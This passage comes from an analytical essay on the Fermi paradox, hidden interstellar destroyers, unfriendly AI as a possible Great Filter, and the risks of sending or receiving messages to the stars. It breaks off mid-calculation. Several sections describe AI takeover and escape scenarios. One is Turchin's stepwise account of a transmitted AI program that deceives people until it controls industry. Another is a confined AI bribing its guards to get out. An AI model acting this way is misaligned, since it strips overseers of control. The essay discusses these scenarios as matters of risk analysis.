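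Smith also asks who would carry out the exterminations if everyone were hiding. A hunter can watch safely, since a telescope only receives light, but it can't destroy a planet without using a lot of energy. If attacks are common enough to frighten every civilization in the Galaxy, astronomers might expect to see one. If they are too rare or too faint for anyone to see, it is less clear how every civilization learned to fear them. Civilizations could work out the danger by reasoning alone, but they would all have to reach the same conclusion.

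### Why an AI that replaced its makers should be visible

Civilizations might also destroy themselves by building an AI they can't control. This explanation doesn't require a hostile outsider to find them, and it easily accounts for humanity's survival, because we have not yet built such an AI. But the AI would still exist after destroying its makers, so its silence would also need explaining.

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") took its argument from Hanson's remark that a future disaster explaining the silence "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An AI that killed its makers and then spread to other stars would itself have passed the filter.

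The researcher Katja Grace developed this argument in 2010. If humanity is about to build an AI that will take over all the space it can reach, then probably nobody in our part of the universe has done so before, since otherwise we would see the results or not exist. In that case, the whole Great Filter must be behind us. Evidence that the filter is ahead is therefore evidence against an AI of this kind in our future.

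Suppose a million civilizations in the Galaxy had reached humanity's stage, and one in a hundred had lost control of an expanding AI. There would have been 10,000 such AIs, any of which could have reached Earth. Someone who is confident that AI usually escapes its makers should therefore conclude that civilizations like ours are very rare. That rarity would not make AI safe. The 2012 post points out that intelligent life might arise on only one planet in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) and still have only a one in ten chance of surviving the development of advanced AI.

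Armstrong reduced the argument to a paragraph in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014). A civilization with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must act before anyone builds AI. If AI is easy, humanity could already have built it, so the filter must be behind us.

One gap in this argument is that something else might destroy civilizations just before they develop AI. Almost all of them would have to meet that danger at that point, even though different species might invent things in different orders.

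Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, also rejects AI as the filter. An AI that drove its makers extinct would be their successor, so we would still need to explain why we do not see it.

A commenter on the 2012 post suggested that AIs might spread too fast for us to see them coming. At 99.9% of light speed, an AI that set out from 100,000 light years away would arrive about 100 years after the first light from its departure. This explains why we might not see an AI that is on its way, but not why none arrived in the billions of years before humans evolved. As another commenter replied, if these AIs were common, most civilizations that see empty skies would have appeared much earlier than ours did.

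### Destructive AIs that fail or stay at home

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion, largely by elimination. Natural disasters seem too rare to be the filter, climate change is slow enough to allow a response, and humanity has survived decades with nuclear weapons. AI could act quickly, and we understand it poorly. Bailey expects a sufficiently capable AI to develop goals its designers never intended and to compete with humans as a second intelligent species, as modern humans competed with Neanderthals.

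Bailey argues from instrumental convergence that the AI would want power and resources whatever its final goals. This would make it more dangerous, but also more likely to expand and be visible. Bailey also suggests that an AI built by some earlier species might now be moving through the cosmos and wiping out any biological competitors that reveal themselves. Such an AI is a berserker with a different origin, so the same questions apply about why it stays hidden and why it has spared us.

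The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in 2024 that AI may destroy most civilizations before they can settle other planets, and that civilizations therefore typically last less than 200 years. If so, few would be transmitting at any one time, which fits the failure of radio searches. The proposal does not explain the absence of settlers unless the AIs disappear too. Garrett describes one way this could happen: military AI systems escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and its machines.

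An AI might also kill its makers and then break down because it had relied on them to run power stations, mines and chip factories. But an AI that planned well would wait until it could manage without them, so this failure seems more likely with automated weapons or a badly designed system than with a superintelligence. Even then, if enough complex life survived, another intelligent species might evolve and build a new civilization.

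Other AIs might survive but not expand into space. A comment on the 2012 post gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the signal that measures its success and sets it as high as possible. Such an AI might want nothing else. Bostrom's argument about modest goals suggests that it could still expand, because it would want to protect the signal and could use distant resources to do so.

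Overcoming Bias' *Two Types of Future Filters* suggests a better motive for staying at home. It describes a world government that forbids expansion because colonists might travel beyond its control. An AI that ruled one planetary system could have the same worry about its own copies, since it could not supervise them across interstellar distances and their goals might change. Such an AI could seize power from its makers, prevent anyone from leaving and remain invisible to us.

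But nearly every AI would have to fail or make the same choice. Kipping's figure implies that more than one launch per million galaxies would have filled at least half the universe. If each galaxy had produced just a thousand AIs, that limit would allow no more than about one in a billion of them to have expanded. Alexander also finds it hard to believe that almost every advanced civilization would fall to unfriendly AI.

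It would be more plausible that every AI stays quiet if they all had the same reason, such as fear of a much older AI. The older AI would then be the real filter, and supporters of this idea would have to explain how it found everyone else, stayed out of sight and spared us.

### What silence adds to a hidden destroyer

Supporters of any of these theories can explain a failed search by adding that the intelligence is good at hiding. But if a theory predicts silence whatever happens, observing silence is only weak evidence for it.

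Bayes' rule makes this precise. We start with a probability for each theory, multiply it by the chance of observing what we did if that theory is true, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The starting probabilities, the chances of silence and the chances of our survival below are all invented for illustration.

| Theory | Before looking | Chance of silence | After silence | After silence and our survival |
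|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations are extremely rare | 50% | 100% | 90.2% | 98.1% |
| Civilizations are common and visible | 45% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| A hidden destroyer stops them | 5% | 100% | 9.0% | 1.0% |

Silence raises the probability of a hidden destroyer from 5% to 9%, because it almost rules out common and visible civilizations. But it is not evidence for a destroyer over rarity, which remains ten times as likely.

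The last column assumes that a destroyer had only a 10% chance of sparing us until now, and that we were certain to survive under the other two theories. The probability of a destroyer then falls to 1%, below its starting value. The result depends on the kind of destroyer. A machine triggered by radio might have had a 90% chance of sparing us so far, because its attack could still be on the way, and the final probability would then be 8.2%. A machine that had swept the Galaxy for life for billions of years might have had a one in a thousand chance of missing us, which gives a final probability of 0.01%.

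Some people would not count our survival as evidence, because we could not have observed our own extinction. They would leave the probability of the destroyer hypothesis at 9%.

Adding concealment to a theory also makes the theory less probable before we look. Suppose we give destroyers of all kinds a 5% chance of existing and think that a fifth of them would hide perfectly. The rest would escape notice only 10% of the time. The chance that there is a destroyer and we observe silence is then

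(0.01 × 1) + (0.04 × 0.1) = 1.4%.

Someone who assumes that all destroyers hide would use 5% here, which would make the theory look more than three times as probable as it should.

A comment on *The Great Filter isn’t magic either* describes another problem with repeated searches. Every failed search makes a hidden enemy less likely to exist, but it also means that any enemy that does exist must be better at hiding than we thought. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a destroyer exists, and half of the possible destroyers would have left debris in the asteroid belt. If a thorough survey finds no debris, our estimate should fall to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. The survey could not have found any of the destroyers we still consider possible. After enough failed searches, we either stop believing in the enemy or start to imagine it as almost all-powerful.

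The commenter advises starting with the weakest destroyer that could do the job, using technology humans can roughly imagine, and ruling it out before considering a slightly stronger one. The commenter would also avoid guessing at the destroyer's motives.

### An empty galaxy without a destroyer

The starting probability for rarity in the table is close to the 52% that Sandberg and colleagues give for our being alone in the Galaxy. They reach it by correcting how people use the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake introduced in the 1960s to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy. It multiplies seven factors:

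N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of those stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each of those systems. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, f_i is the fraction of life-bearing planets where it becomes intelligent, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable.

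Most people use a single best guess for each factor, which treats a very uncertain number as if it were known. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the mistake with an invented example. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations, and the chance of it having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we repeatedly pick each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small at once, which makes their product tiny.

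Sandberg and colleagues then did this with real estimates, randomly combining published values for each factor in the Drake equation. The average result was 53 million civilizations in the Galaxy, but with a 30% chance of fewer than one. When they used their own judgement of the uncertainty, the average was 27 million and the chance of fewer than one was 52%. They also found a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. A few extremely crowded possibilities produce the high averages, so the average is a poor guide to what we should expect to see.

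Most of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life. Nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet, and Sandberg and colleagues think a reasonable range spans at least 200 orders of magnitude. Silence should therefore mainly change our beliefs about the past. In their calculations, it lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, but lowers the median estimate of how long civilizations last by at most about half.

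If Sandberg and colleagues are right that an empty galaxy was always a serious possibility, there may be no Fermi paradox to solve, and we do not need a destroyer to explain the silence. They note that people propose theories such as universal hiding because these would solve the paradox, and that there is little independent reason to believe them.

### How uncertain is the origin of life?

Lane disagrees about the biology. He argues that life began early on Earth, that chemists have recently overcome many apparent obstacles to explaining its origin, and that complex cells and intelligence could evolve by many routes. He also cites an estimate by Cai and colleagues of 2.8 to 3.6 million possible technological civilizations in the Galaxy. This figure assumes that once life begins on a suitable planet, it produces technology within 5 billion years. If only one in a billion of those planets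 did so, the expected number of civilizations in the Galaxy would be about 0.003.

Lane's view greatly affects the case for a hidden destroyer. Someone who accepted it might start with probabilities of 5% for rare civilizations, 90% for common and visible ones, and 5% for a hidden destroyer. With the same chances of silence as before, the silent sky would raise the destroyer's probability to 46%. Our survival would barely reduce this figure if the destroyer, like Lane's watchers, spared young civilizations until they became dangerous.

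The early appearance of life is weaker evidence than it seems, because a planet where life began late might not have had time to produce observers. Laboratory progress on the origin of life could matter more, because the estimate by Sandberg and colleagues depends on a very wide range of possible rates for it. Suppose the Galaxy would have ten million civilizations if life began on every suitable planet. It would then probably be empty only if life began on fewer than about one in ten million of those planets. Sandberg and colleagues use a bell curve centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which gives a 44% chance that life is that rare. The chance would fall to 8% with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, and to about 0.02% with a standard deviation of 2.

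The wide range comes partly from a model in which molecules find the right arrangement by random search, which could take many orders of magnitude longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do not search at random. Lane thinks selection also guided chemistry before life began. Sandberg and colleagues consider this speculative. If chemists demonstrated a prebiotic selection process that worked in ordinary conditions on a young planet, an empty galaxy would become much more surprising.

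Bailey objects to the idea that intelligent life is rare, arguing that we should assume Earth is a typical rocky planet. But any observers must come from a planet where life began and became intelligent, so Earth may be typical of those planets and still be very unusual among rocky planets overall.

### Counting observers and hidden causes

Grace's 2010 argument suggests another reply. She used the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for theories that predict more observers in your position. Suppose two theories otherwise seem equally likely, but one predicts a single civilization at our stage and the other predicts a million. Under this assumption, finding yourself in such a civilization makes the second theory a million times as likely as the first.

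If we apply the rule to the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues, universes where life is rare lose almost all their probability. Most of that probability moves to universes where many civilizations reach our stage and then something stops them. This could be a hidden destroyer, but any other late filter would fit equally well. The rule also makes destroyers that wait more probable than those that kill life early, because early killing leaves fewer observers like us.

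Many philosophers distrust the rule because it would make us almost certain, before looking at the sky, that the universe is crowded. Kipping also considers the rule when discussing why we see no probes, and Centauri Dreams notes that there is still no definitive theory of how to reason about our own existence.

Sandberg and colleagues also treat the factors in the Drake equation as independent, and assume that between 1% and 100% of intelligent species become detectable. A destroyer could push that fraction close to zero everywhere at once. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if the fraction were much more uncertain, and they separately consider the possibility that all civilizations are invisible for a common reason.

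From their figures, we can estimate that a 10% chance of such a common reason would lower the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy, given the absence of settlers, from 99.6% to about 91%. A 50% chance would lower it to about 68%. Finding a derelict weapon in the solar system, or seeing an attack on another planet, would be much better evidence for a destroyer than further silence.

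## Decisions about sending and receiving interstellar messages

Nobody can tell from the absence of detected signals whether a hostile listener exists, but people have already sent messages to the stars. The Arecibo message of 1974 went towards M13, a star cluster so distant that no answer could arrive for about 50,000 years. Some later senders chose much closer targets. For example, a message now on its way to the planet GJ 273 b should arrive in 2029, and a reply could reach Earth as early as 2041, as Caballero (2022) notes in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*.

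Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending such messages as

U = pM − C.

Here p is the chance that someone detects the message, M is the average value to humanity of their response, and C is the cost of transmitting. Disagreements about active signalling are mostly about whether M is positive or negative, which depends on what the listeners want.

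### The case for restraint

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, usually means listening. Active SETI instead sends signals to provoke a response from a civilization whose abilities, intentions and distance nobody knows. For this reason the former American diplomat Michaud, in *Active SETI Is Not Scientific Research*, treats it as a matter of public policy. Michaud proposes that nobody should transmit a signal stronger than the Earth's ordinary radio leakage, including its radars, without international consultation. This rule does not require assuming that aliens are hostile. Michaud quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought it just as unscientific to credit distant intelligences with wisdom as with murderous impulses.

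Brin, in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, argues that physics allows an attack, but he does not claim that one is likely either. A rocket travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could do terrible damage if it hit the Earth, and a probe already in the solar system could steer asteroids towards us. Brin wants a broad public discussion before anyone sends more messages. His model is the Asilomar process, in which geneticists met to discuss the dangers of their research and agreed on safety measures that let the work continue.

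Brin and Michaud helped draft two sets of guidelines in the 1980s and early 1990s. The first covered what to do after detecting a signal, and the second called for international consultation before sending new messages. Later meetings removed the consultation requirement, and both men resigned from SETI committees in protest.

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, objects that such a consultation would always forbid transmission, because nobody can rule out a disaster and the committee would accept no risk of extinction. Brin replies that other sciences have been careful without stopping. He also thinks a permanent ban is impossible, because within a decade or two private individuals will own lasers that other civilizations could detect. Restraint would then be hard to maintain, because a single group could end it by transmitting.

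Supporters of restraint also point out that everyone else seems to be quiet, perhaps because older civilizations know of a danger that we don't. The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who has sent several messages himself, thought instead that the others might be timid and need encouragement from us, Brin reports. Both explanations assume that other civilizations exist and have a motive for staying silent.

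### The case for sending

Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, which promotes active signalling, hopes to reach civilizations that are listening but not transmitting. In *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*, an interview with Mounk, he argues that any civilization we contact will probably be much older than ours, because if civilizations typically used radio for only a century, two would hardly ever overlap in a universe 13 billion years old. The older civilization may be waiting for us to show that we are serious, although we usually expect the older side to transmit.

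Vakoch suggests in Space.com's *This Is Why Sending Messages to Aliens Might Be a Good Idea* that sending powerful signals to nearby stars could test a version of the zoo hypothesis in which our neighbours require us to make the first move. A reply would settle the question, but silence would prove little, because the neighbours might be waiting for a different kind of message or a more mature species.

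Some people want to send messages for the listeners' sake. Zaitsev's *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* describes the purpose as telling other civilizations that they are not alone. Someone with this aim might transmit even if humanity gained nothing, but would still have to consider the risk to everyone else on Earth.

Vakoch also disputes Hawking's comparison with Columbus, because the people of the Americas never invited Columbus and keeping quiet did not protect them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks silence guarantees safety, but Columbus was already exploring, so we can't learn from his example whether a message might attract someone who would otherwise have stayed at home.

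### Does silence still protect us?

Another common reply is that we have already revealed ourselves. Our radio and television signals have been leaking into space for about a century, and oxygen in the atmosphere has been a sign of life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years. Silence now might do little to protect us from anyone who wanted to harm us.

How much silence protects us depends on what would provoke an attack. Silence is useless against a machine that destroys every planet with life, although Brin agrees that our survival makes such a machine very unlikely. It is also useless against a watcher in the solar system, which could see the lights of our cities. It can help only if a listener would attack a technological civilization but has not yet detected ours.

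Many civilizations could be in that position. Our broadcasts have reached only the stars within about 100 light years, or roughly 12,000 of the Galaxy's 100 billion. Further away, a telescope could detect our oxygen but not our technology. The broadcasts will keep travelling, but they are weak. Brin cites a calculation by Shostak that even the leakage of the 1980s, our noisiest decade, would fade into the background fairly quickly unless an enormous antenna was kept pointed at the Earth. But Vakoch expects that in a couple of centuries human instruments will be able to detect such leakage from 500 light years away, and an older civilization may have had better instruments for a long time.

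Suppose that 90% of the dangerous listeners in the path of a message would eventually have found us anyway, through our atmosphere or broadcasts. The message then exposes us only to the other 10%, so sending it is less dangerous than it first appears, but not harmless.

It also weakens the case for sending, because a message can't attract anyone new if everyone who matters has already found us. Vakoch can answer that a message would show our willingness to talk, which the oxygen in our atmosphere does not. But a watcher that has been deciding whether we are dangerous, like those in Lane's hypothesis, might take the message as a sign that we have advanced too far.

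### Caballero's estimate of malicious civilizations

Caballero tries to quantify the danger. He assumes that other civilizations are as likely to attack us as we would be to attack them once we could travel to nearby stars, and he uses the history of invasions to estimate how likely we would be to attack.

1. Between 1915 and 2022, 51 of the world's 195 countries invaded another. Caballero multiplies each country's share of all these invasions by its share of world military spending, adds up the results and divides by 195. This gives 0.026%, which he raises to 0.028% to allow for uncertainty.
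2. Over about 50 years, invasions became 1.15% less frequent each year while energy use grew by 2.24% a year. At that rate, humanity will use 10¹⁶ watts in about 260 years, which Caballero takes as the level of a civilization capable of nearby interstellar travel. By then the 0.028% will have fallen to 0.0014%.
3. He multiplies this by 15,785, a high estimate of the number of civilizations in the Galaxy, and gets 0.22 malicious civilizations.
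4. He spreads these over at least 40 billion habitable planets and concludes that a planet we message has a 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ % chance of being home to one.

The last step is wrong, because dividing 0.22 by 40 billion gives about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ %, a hundred times less than the published figure. Caballero puts the yearly chance of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at 10⁻⁶ % and says that his figure is about two orders of magnitude lower. The published figure is 18 times lower, and the corrected one is about 1,800 times lower. He also calculates that we could send 18,000 messages before the risk equalled the yearly chance of a smaller impact that would still cause a global catastrophe.

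The first step is a more serious problem because the countries' shares of all invasions add up to 100% however many invasions there are. Caballero would have got the same answer if every country had invaded others ten times as often. About two-thirds of the 0.026% comes from the United States, because it has the most invasions on his list and by far the largest military budget.

Other readings of the same history give very different results. Without the assumption that invasions will keep becoming rarer for another 260 years, Caballero's method gives 4.4 malicious civilizations. If we also replace the 0.028% with the share of countries that invaded anyone, which is 26%, the estimate rises to about 4,100. The historical record doesn't show which of these estimates applies to aliens.

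Human invasions are poor evidence about a machine that destroys every transmitter it detects, or about a civilization that has never invaded anyone but is caught in a Hobbesian trap. The fourth step also assumes that only the target planet receives the message, but a radio beam continues past its target and widens as it travels. Michaud (2014), in *Seeking Contact*, accepts that analogies with human history are all we have until we find another civilization, and concludes that some prudence is warranted. This is a more reasonable use of the historical record than calculating a figure to three significant digits from it.

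### How a received message could do harm

A civilization that never transmits could still receive something dangerous, although listening looks safer than sending because it reveals nothing about us. The astronomer Fred Hoyle used the idea of a dangerous message in the novel *A for Andromeda*, in which scientists build a computer from instructions in an alien signal and the computer turns against them.

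In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), the particle physicist Richard Carrigan considered whether an alien signal could infect the computers that analyse it. Critics replied that an alien programmer could not write a virus for machines it had never seen. In iTnews' *ET could hack internet*, Shostak added that SETI experiments average the signal over time, which destroys any detailed message. In *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the idea the most bizarre "movie-plot threat" to date.

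These are good objections to automatic infection, but averaging would protect us only until the first detection, because astronomers would then build instruments to recover the full message. People might also cause the harm themselves by translating the message and following its instructions. Carrigan developed this possibility in a second paper in 2006. According to a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), a civilization could send huge amounts of information cheaply at the speed of light, and a message could be so large that nobody would see what it was for.

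Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, describes how such an attack might work:

1. The sender creates a beacon that is obviously artificial, such as a star with huge structures around it. Astronomers notice it and point radio telescopes at it.
2. A weaker transmitter near the beacon repeats a long message. At 100 bits a second, it can send about 3 billion bits in a year.
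3. Pictures in the message teach the receivers a set of symbols, for example by showing electrical components next to the signs for them.
4. The sender uses these symbols to describe a very simple computer. The receivers don't have to build it, because an ordinary computer can imitate it.
5. The message includes a program for this computer, along with a reason to run it. The sender might promise cures for diseases, power over rivals, protection from an enemy or access to a galactic library.
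6. Somebody runs the program. It is an AI that can improve itself, and it persuades or deceives people until it controls enough industry to do without them.
7. The AI pursues the goal its sender gave it, which probably includes building transmitters to send the message on.

The receivers could refuse to run the program at the sixth step, but everyone with access to it would have to refuse. If 10,000 people had a copy and each had a one in a thousand chance of running it, somebody almost certainly would. Governments might also run it out of fear that a rival would do so first, even if none of them trusted the sender.

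Inspecting the message might not make it safe. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, point out that even a document format can be a full programming language, and that unpacking a compressed message means running the sender's instructions. They imagine an AI confined to a computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, and later offers to save a guard's dying daughter.

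Hippke and Learned argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually get out. A constant 1% chance each year would add up to a 63% chance within a century. But its keepers could switch the machine off after a year, or improve their precautions. The argument shows that nobody can make a complex message perfectly safe, which is also true of most useful technologies. Hippke and Learned think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

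### Which messages would spread

Turchin expects hostile messages to be much more common than hostile civilizations. Suppose that one civilization broadcasts an encyclopedia and another broadcasts a program that turns its receivers into transmitters. Civilizations that receive the encyclopedia may not rebroadcast it, but each one that runs the program sends out new copies, so the program spreads even if very few civilizations would write one. Its first author might have intended it only to do research and report back, and a later error could have made it destructive.

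He estimates that humanity devotes about a hundred-millionth of its resources to active signalling, whereas a civilization controlled by the program would devote a large share. One such civilization might therefore send as many signals as ten million ordinary ones. If he is right, an interstellar message would probably come from a sender that gains when others obey it, even if nearly all civilizations in the galaxy are friendly.

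Messages also have an advantage over ships because they travel at the speed of light. If a civilization expands at half that speed, its ships have reached only an eighth of the space that its first messages have reached. It could use messages to recruit or disable anyone living in the other seven-eighths. The advantage shrinks as ships get faster. At 90% of the speed of light, ships have yet to reach 27% of the space that messages have reached, and at 99% they have yet to reach only 3%.

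Selection favors messages that receivers pass on, whether or not they are harmful. People might gladly forward a message that contained cures for their diseases and a request to share it. Harmful messages have an advantage only if seizing a civilization's resources produces many more copies than winning its goodwill.

Astronomers have not found a beacon, which also counts against the theory, because a sender with a small part of a galaxy's energy could make one visible across most of the universe. A supporter could reply that the sender might prefer a civilization with fast computers but no advanced AI of its own, and design a signal that only such a civilization could find. A less advanced civilization might have too much time to study the message. When people first detected radio waves from space in 1932, electronic computers did not exist, so they would have had decades to study a program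 before they could run it. Such a selective sender is possible, but assuming one adds another detail to the theory to explain the lack of a signal.

Turchin adds the condition that young civilizations are common enough to provide victims but rarely become powerful, because powerful civilizations would soon fill the space between sender and victim. He concludes that finding such a message would be evidence that most civilizations at our stage die out.

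### Warning others about an AI from Earth

If humans built an AI that escaped their control, it might spread by sending out messages that describe a program to run or a machine to build. Some people have therefore proposed that we broadcast a warning while we still control our transmitters. We would tell other civilizations that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI and that they should never run or build anything described in a signal from here.

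The proposal is partly meant to influence the AI. An AI deciding whether to seize the Earth would weigh the chance of failure against the possible gain. If other civilizations already distrusted signals from Earth, the AI could gain less by spreading through messages, so it would have slightly less reason to take the risk. The broadcast could also ask its listeners to treat an AI well if it had treated its makers well. The possibility of listeners might then lead the AI to spare humanity, even if none existed.

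This works only if the AI thinks such listeners are likely enough to matter and expects them to keep to the bargain. If other AIs are already common, older civilizations would hardly need our warning. A warning could also make later peaceful messages from Earth less credible. The greatest danger is that a frightened listener might strike first, because the warning would reveal that a technological explosion on Earth could be close.

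### What the post-detection protocols say

The International Academy of Astronautics, an association of space experts, first adopted guidelines for handling an alien signal in 1989 and revised them in 2010. The Academy (2026) ratified a new version after a review that involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. According to the SETI Institute (2026), the work was led by Michael Garrett, the astronomer who proposed that AI may be the Great Filter.

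Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026), discoverers should first confirm a signal, ideally with help from other organizations and with different instruments. They should then promptly inform the public, scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Their peer-reviewed report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content". They should also store the data in at least two places and make it available to other scientists.

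Under the declaration, nobody should reply until international consultations through the United Nations and other representative bodies have decided whether to answer and what to say. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, so the declaration does not settle the dispute between Brin and Vakoch. It also contains no rule against running a received program, although a permanent subcommittee would advise on problems that arose after a detection.

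Turchin had recommended nearly the opposite of this openness. He would keep the source of the signal secret, withhold the full message, and forbid anyone to run its programs or build its machines. If a message proved dangerous, a satellite could jam it. He would ideally postpone the search until humanity had its own advanced AI to check messages for threats.

Secrecy is also dangerous because it would leave the decision to a small group, which might be easier to bribe or persuade than the whole scientific community. Other countries might also find the source and suspect the discoverers of hiding something valuable. Publishing the message lets more experts look for a trap but also gives more people the chance to set it off. A compromise would be to announce the discovery immediately and delay publishing any part of the message that looked like a program. This would work only while nobody else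 could receive the same signal.

### When tiny risks point both ways

Many arguments for caution multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Cato Unbound (2014) summarizes an analysis by Hanson in which even a small chance that a hostile civilization hears us outweighs the benefits of sending powerful signals. If a message had a one in a billion chance of causing the deaths of 8 billion people, it would cause eight deaths on average, not counting future generations. The writer Steven Johnson, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* (2017), wants society to define a special class for decisions that create even a slight risk of extinction.

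But silence may also be risky, because contact might save us from a disaster. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, another paper by Turchin, lists requests for help among the ways to prevent a catastrophe. Nielsen (2013), in *SETI, METI, and Existential Risk*, asks whether avoiding every risk could lead to permanent stagnation, which might be an existential catastrophe too. Keith Cooper raises a similar worry in Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017). He thinks Shostak is probably right that a review would always decide against sending, but he doesn't want civilization to be "forever shackled by fear".

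Let a be the chance that sending a message causes our extinction, b the chance that it prevents an extinction that would otherwise happen, and L the loss if humanity dies out. If we ignore smaller gains and losses, sending changes the expected outcome by

(b − a)L.

A larger L raises the stakes but never changes which choice is better. Under the precautionary argument, we should send if a is one in a billion and b is two in a billion, and stay silent if those numbers are swapped. We still need to know whether a or b is larger, and that depends on the motives and abilities of the listeners.

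The strongest reason for silence is that we can end it later, but cannot recall a message. Waiting is most useful if we expect to learn something in the meantime. Haqq-Misra argues that only an actual detection could settle whether contact would be good or bad, so a ban that lasts until we know more would last until the search succeeds. He tries to prove this by reducing the question to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no general method can solve. But the reduction goes the wrong way. To prove that a question is undecidable, one must show that answering it would solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra instead turns his question into one about whether a program stops, which can also be done with easy questions, such as whether a number is even.

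His informal point is more reasonable, but evidence can be useful without settling the matter. For example, the value of a would fall if engineers found that interstellar weapons were impractical. Haqq-Misra also describes a neutral policy, which sets M to zero. People may both search and transmit until one activity succeeds, and then transmission should stop for a global discussion. Setting M to zero assumes that the good and bad outcomes balance exactly, which nobody has any reason to believe.

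Timing is also a reason to stay silent if the main danger comes in the next century. Help could arrive within 100 years only from a civilization within 50 light years, because our message must get there before help can set out. An attacker much further away could still cause our extinction, even if it took thousands of years to reach us. A request for help would therefore expose us to far more possible attackers than rescuers. This matters less if humanity will still need help thousands of years from now.

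The same comparison applies to running a program received in an alien message. Turchin imagines that humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving on its own and receives an alien AI that is equally likely to save us or kill us. Running it would raise our chance of survival from 1% to 50%. But his own account of how messages spread implies that the odds are far worse than even. If one civilization in a thousand were under the control of a hostile program and sent ten million times as many signals as an ordinary one, only about one message in 10,000 would come from an ordinary civilization. Even if every message from an ordinary civilization offered a friendly AI certain to save us, running the program would reduce our chance of survival from 1% to about 0.01%.

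## Use in arguments about building AI and long-run priorities

Hypothetical hostile aliens also appear in arguments about how quickly humanity should build advanced AI, which reach opposite conclusions. Naudé wants to speed up AI development so that we can defend ourselves against alien machines. Michael Garrett, who proposed that AI may be the Great Filter, wants governments to regulate AI quickly and humanity to settle other planets, according to a passage quoted on Slashdot.

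### Naudé's argument for building AI sooner

Naudé points out that many researchers study the danger from AI built by humans, while few consider AI built by anyone else. Much of the existing work aims to solve the alignment problem, or how to give an AI goals that match what humans want. Even a complete solution would not protect us from an alien AI, because we would have no obvious way to influence its goals.

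Naudé argues that an alien AI would be dangerous because it might attack out of fear, as in his strike game, or take the Earth as part of a race to settle the Galaxy, before humans could expand and compete with it. He thinks civilizations would join this race because natural selection may favour those that expand, a larger territory can support far more lives, and a civilization that stays at home may leave resources to an enemy.

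Such a race makes it harder to explain why nobody has arrived. Besides the Great Filter and grabby aliens, Naudé suggests a percolation model, in which settlers fill some parts of the Galaxy densely and leave large gaps. Earth could be in one of these gaps. An alien civilization might then be much closer than the grabby aliens model suggests. He quotes a figure of roughly 500 million years before we would meet a grabby civilization.

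Naudé draws three conclusions about policy:

1. Humanity should speed up the development of AI, because we may need its help to detect alien civilizations and resist them.
2. The economy should keep growing until we can build an aligned superintelligence and expand into the Galaxy. Naudé compares failure to the collapse of Easter Island, whose people could no longer build ocean-going canoes.
3. Researchers should put more effort into Fermi's question, which would help us judge the danger from alien AI and from our own. Meanwhile, we should perhaps keep radio silence.

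The reason for the first conclusion, given in a footnote, is that humanity may eventually face extinction from an alien AI if it lacks artificial general intelligence, but would have "at least a small probability of survival" with it.

Naudé's advice is hard to follow as a whole. He wants humanity to grow until it can settle the Galaxy, but he also repeats a warning from Baum and colleagues against looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. In the dark forest argument, one reason to strike first is the possibility of a technological explosion, so building AI quickly might provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent.

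Naudé admits that both of his arguments may reflect human biases. Machine intelligences might cooperate or avoid one another, and they might have no need to conquer anyone if they could make whatever they wanted where they were. These possibilities weaken the case for hurrying to build AI, because they would reduce the danger from aliens without making our own AI any safer.

### How near the threat would have to be

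The footnote compares building AI with never building it, which is a different choice from whether to build it sooner or later. If we built AI a century later and it worked, it could still protect us from every attack after that. Building it sooner helps only against attacks that come during that century.

Let T be the number of years by which hurrying brings our AI defences forward, W the average wait for an alien attack that would otherwise destroy us, and f the share of such attacks that AI could defeat. If an attack is equally likely in every year and W is much longer than T, hurrying has a chance of about fT/W of saving us from aliens. But it also gives researchers less time to learn how to control AI. If d is the resulting increase in the chance that our own AI destroys us, hurrying makes us safer only when

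fT/W > d.

Suppose that hurrying saves 20 years and that AI could defeat half of all attacks.

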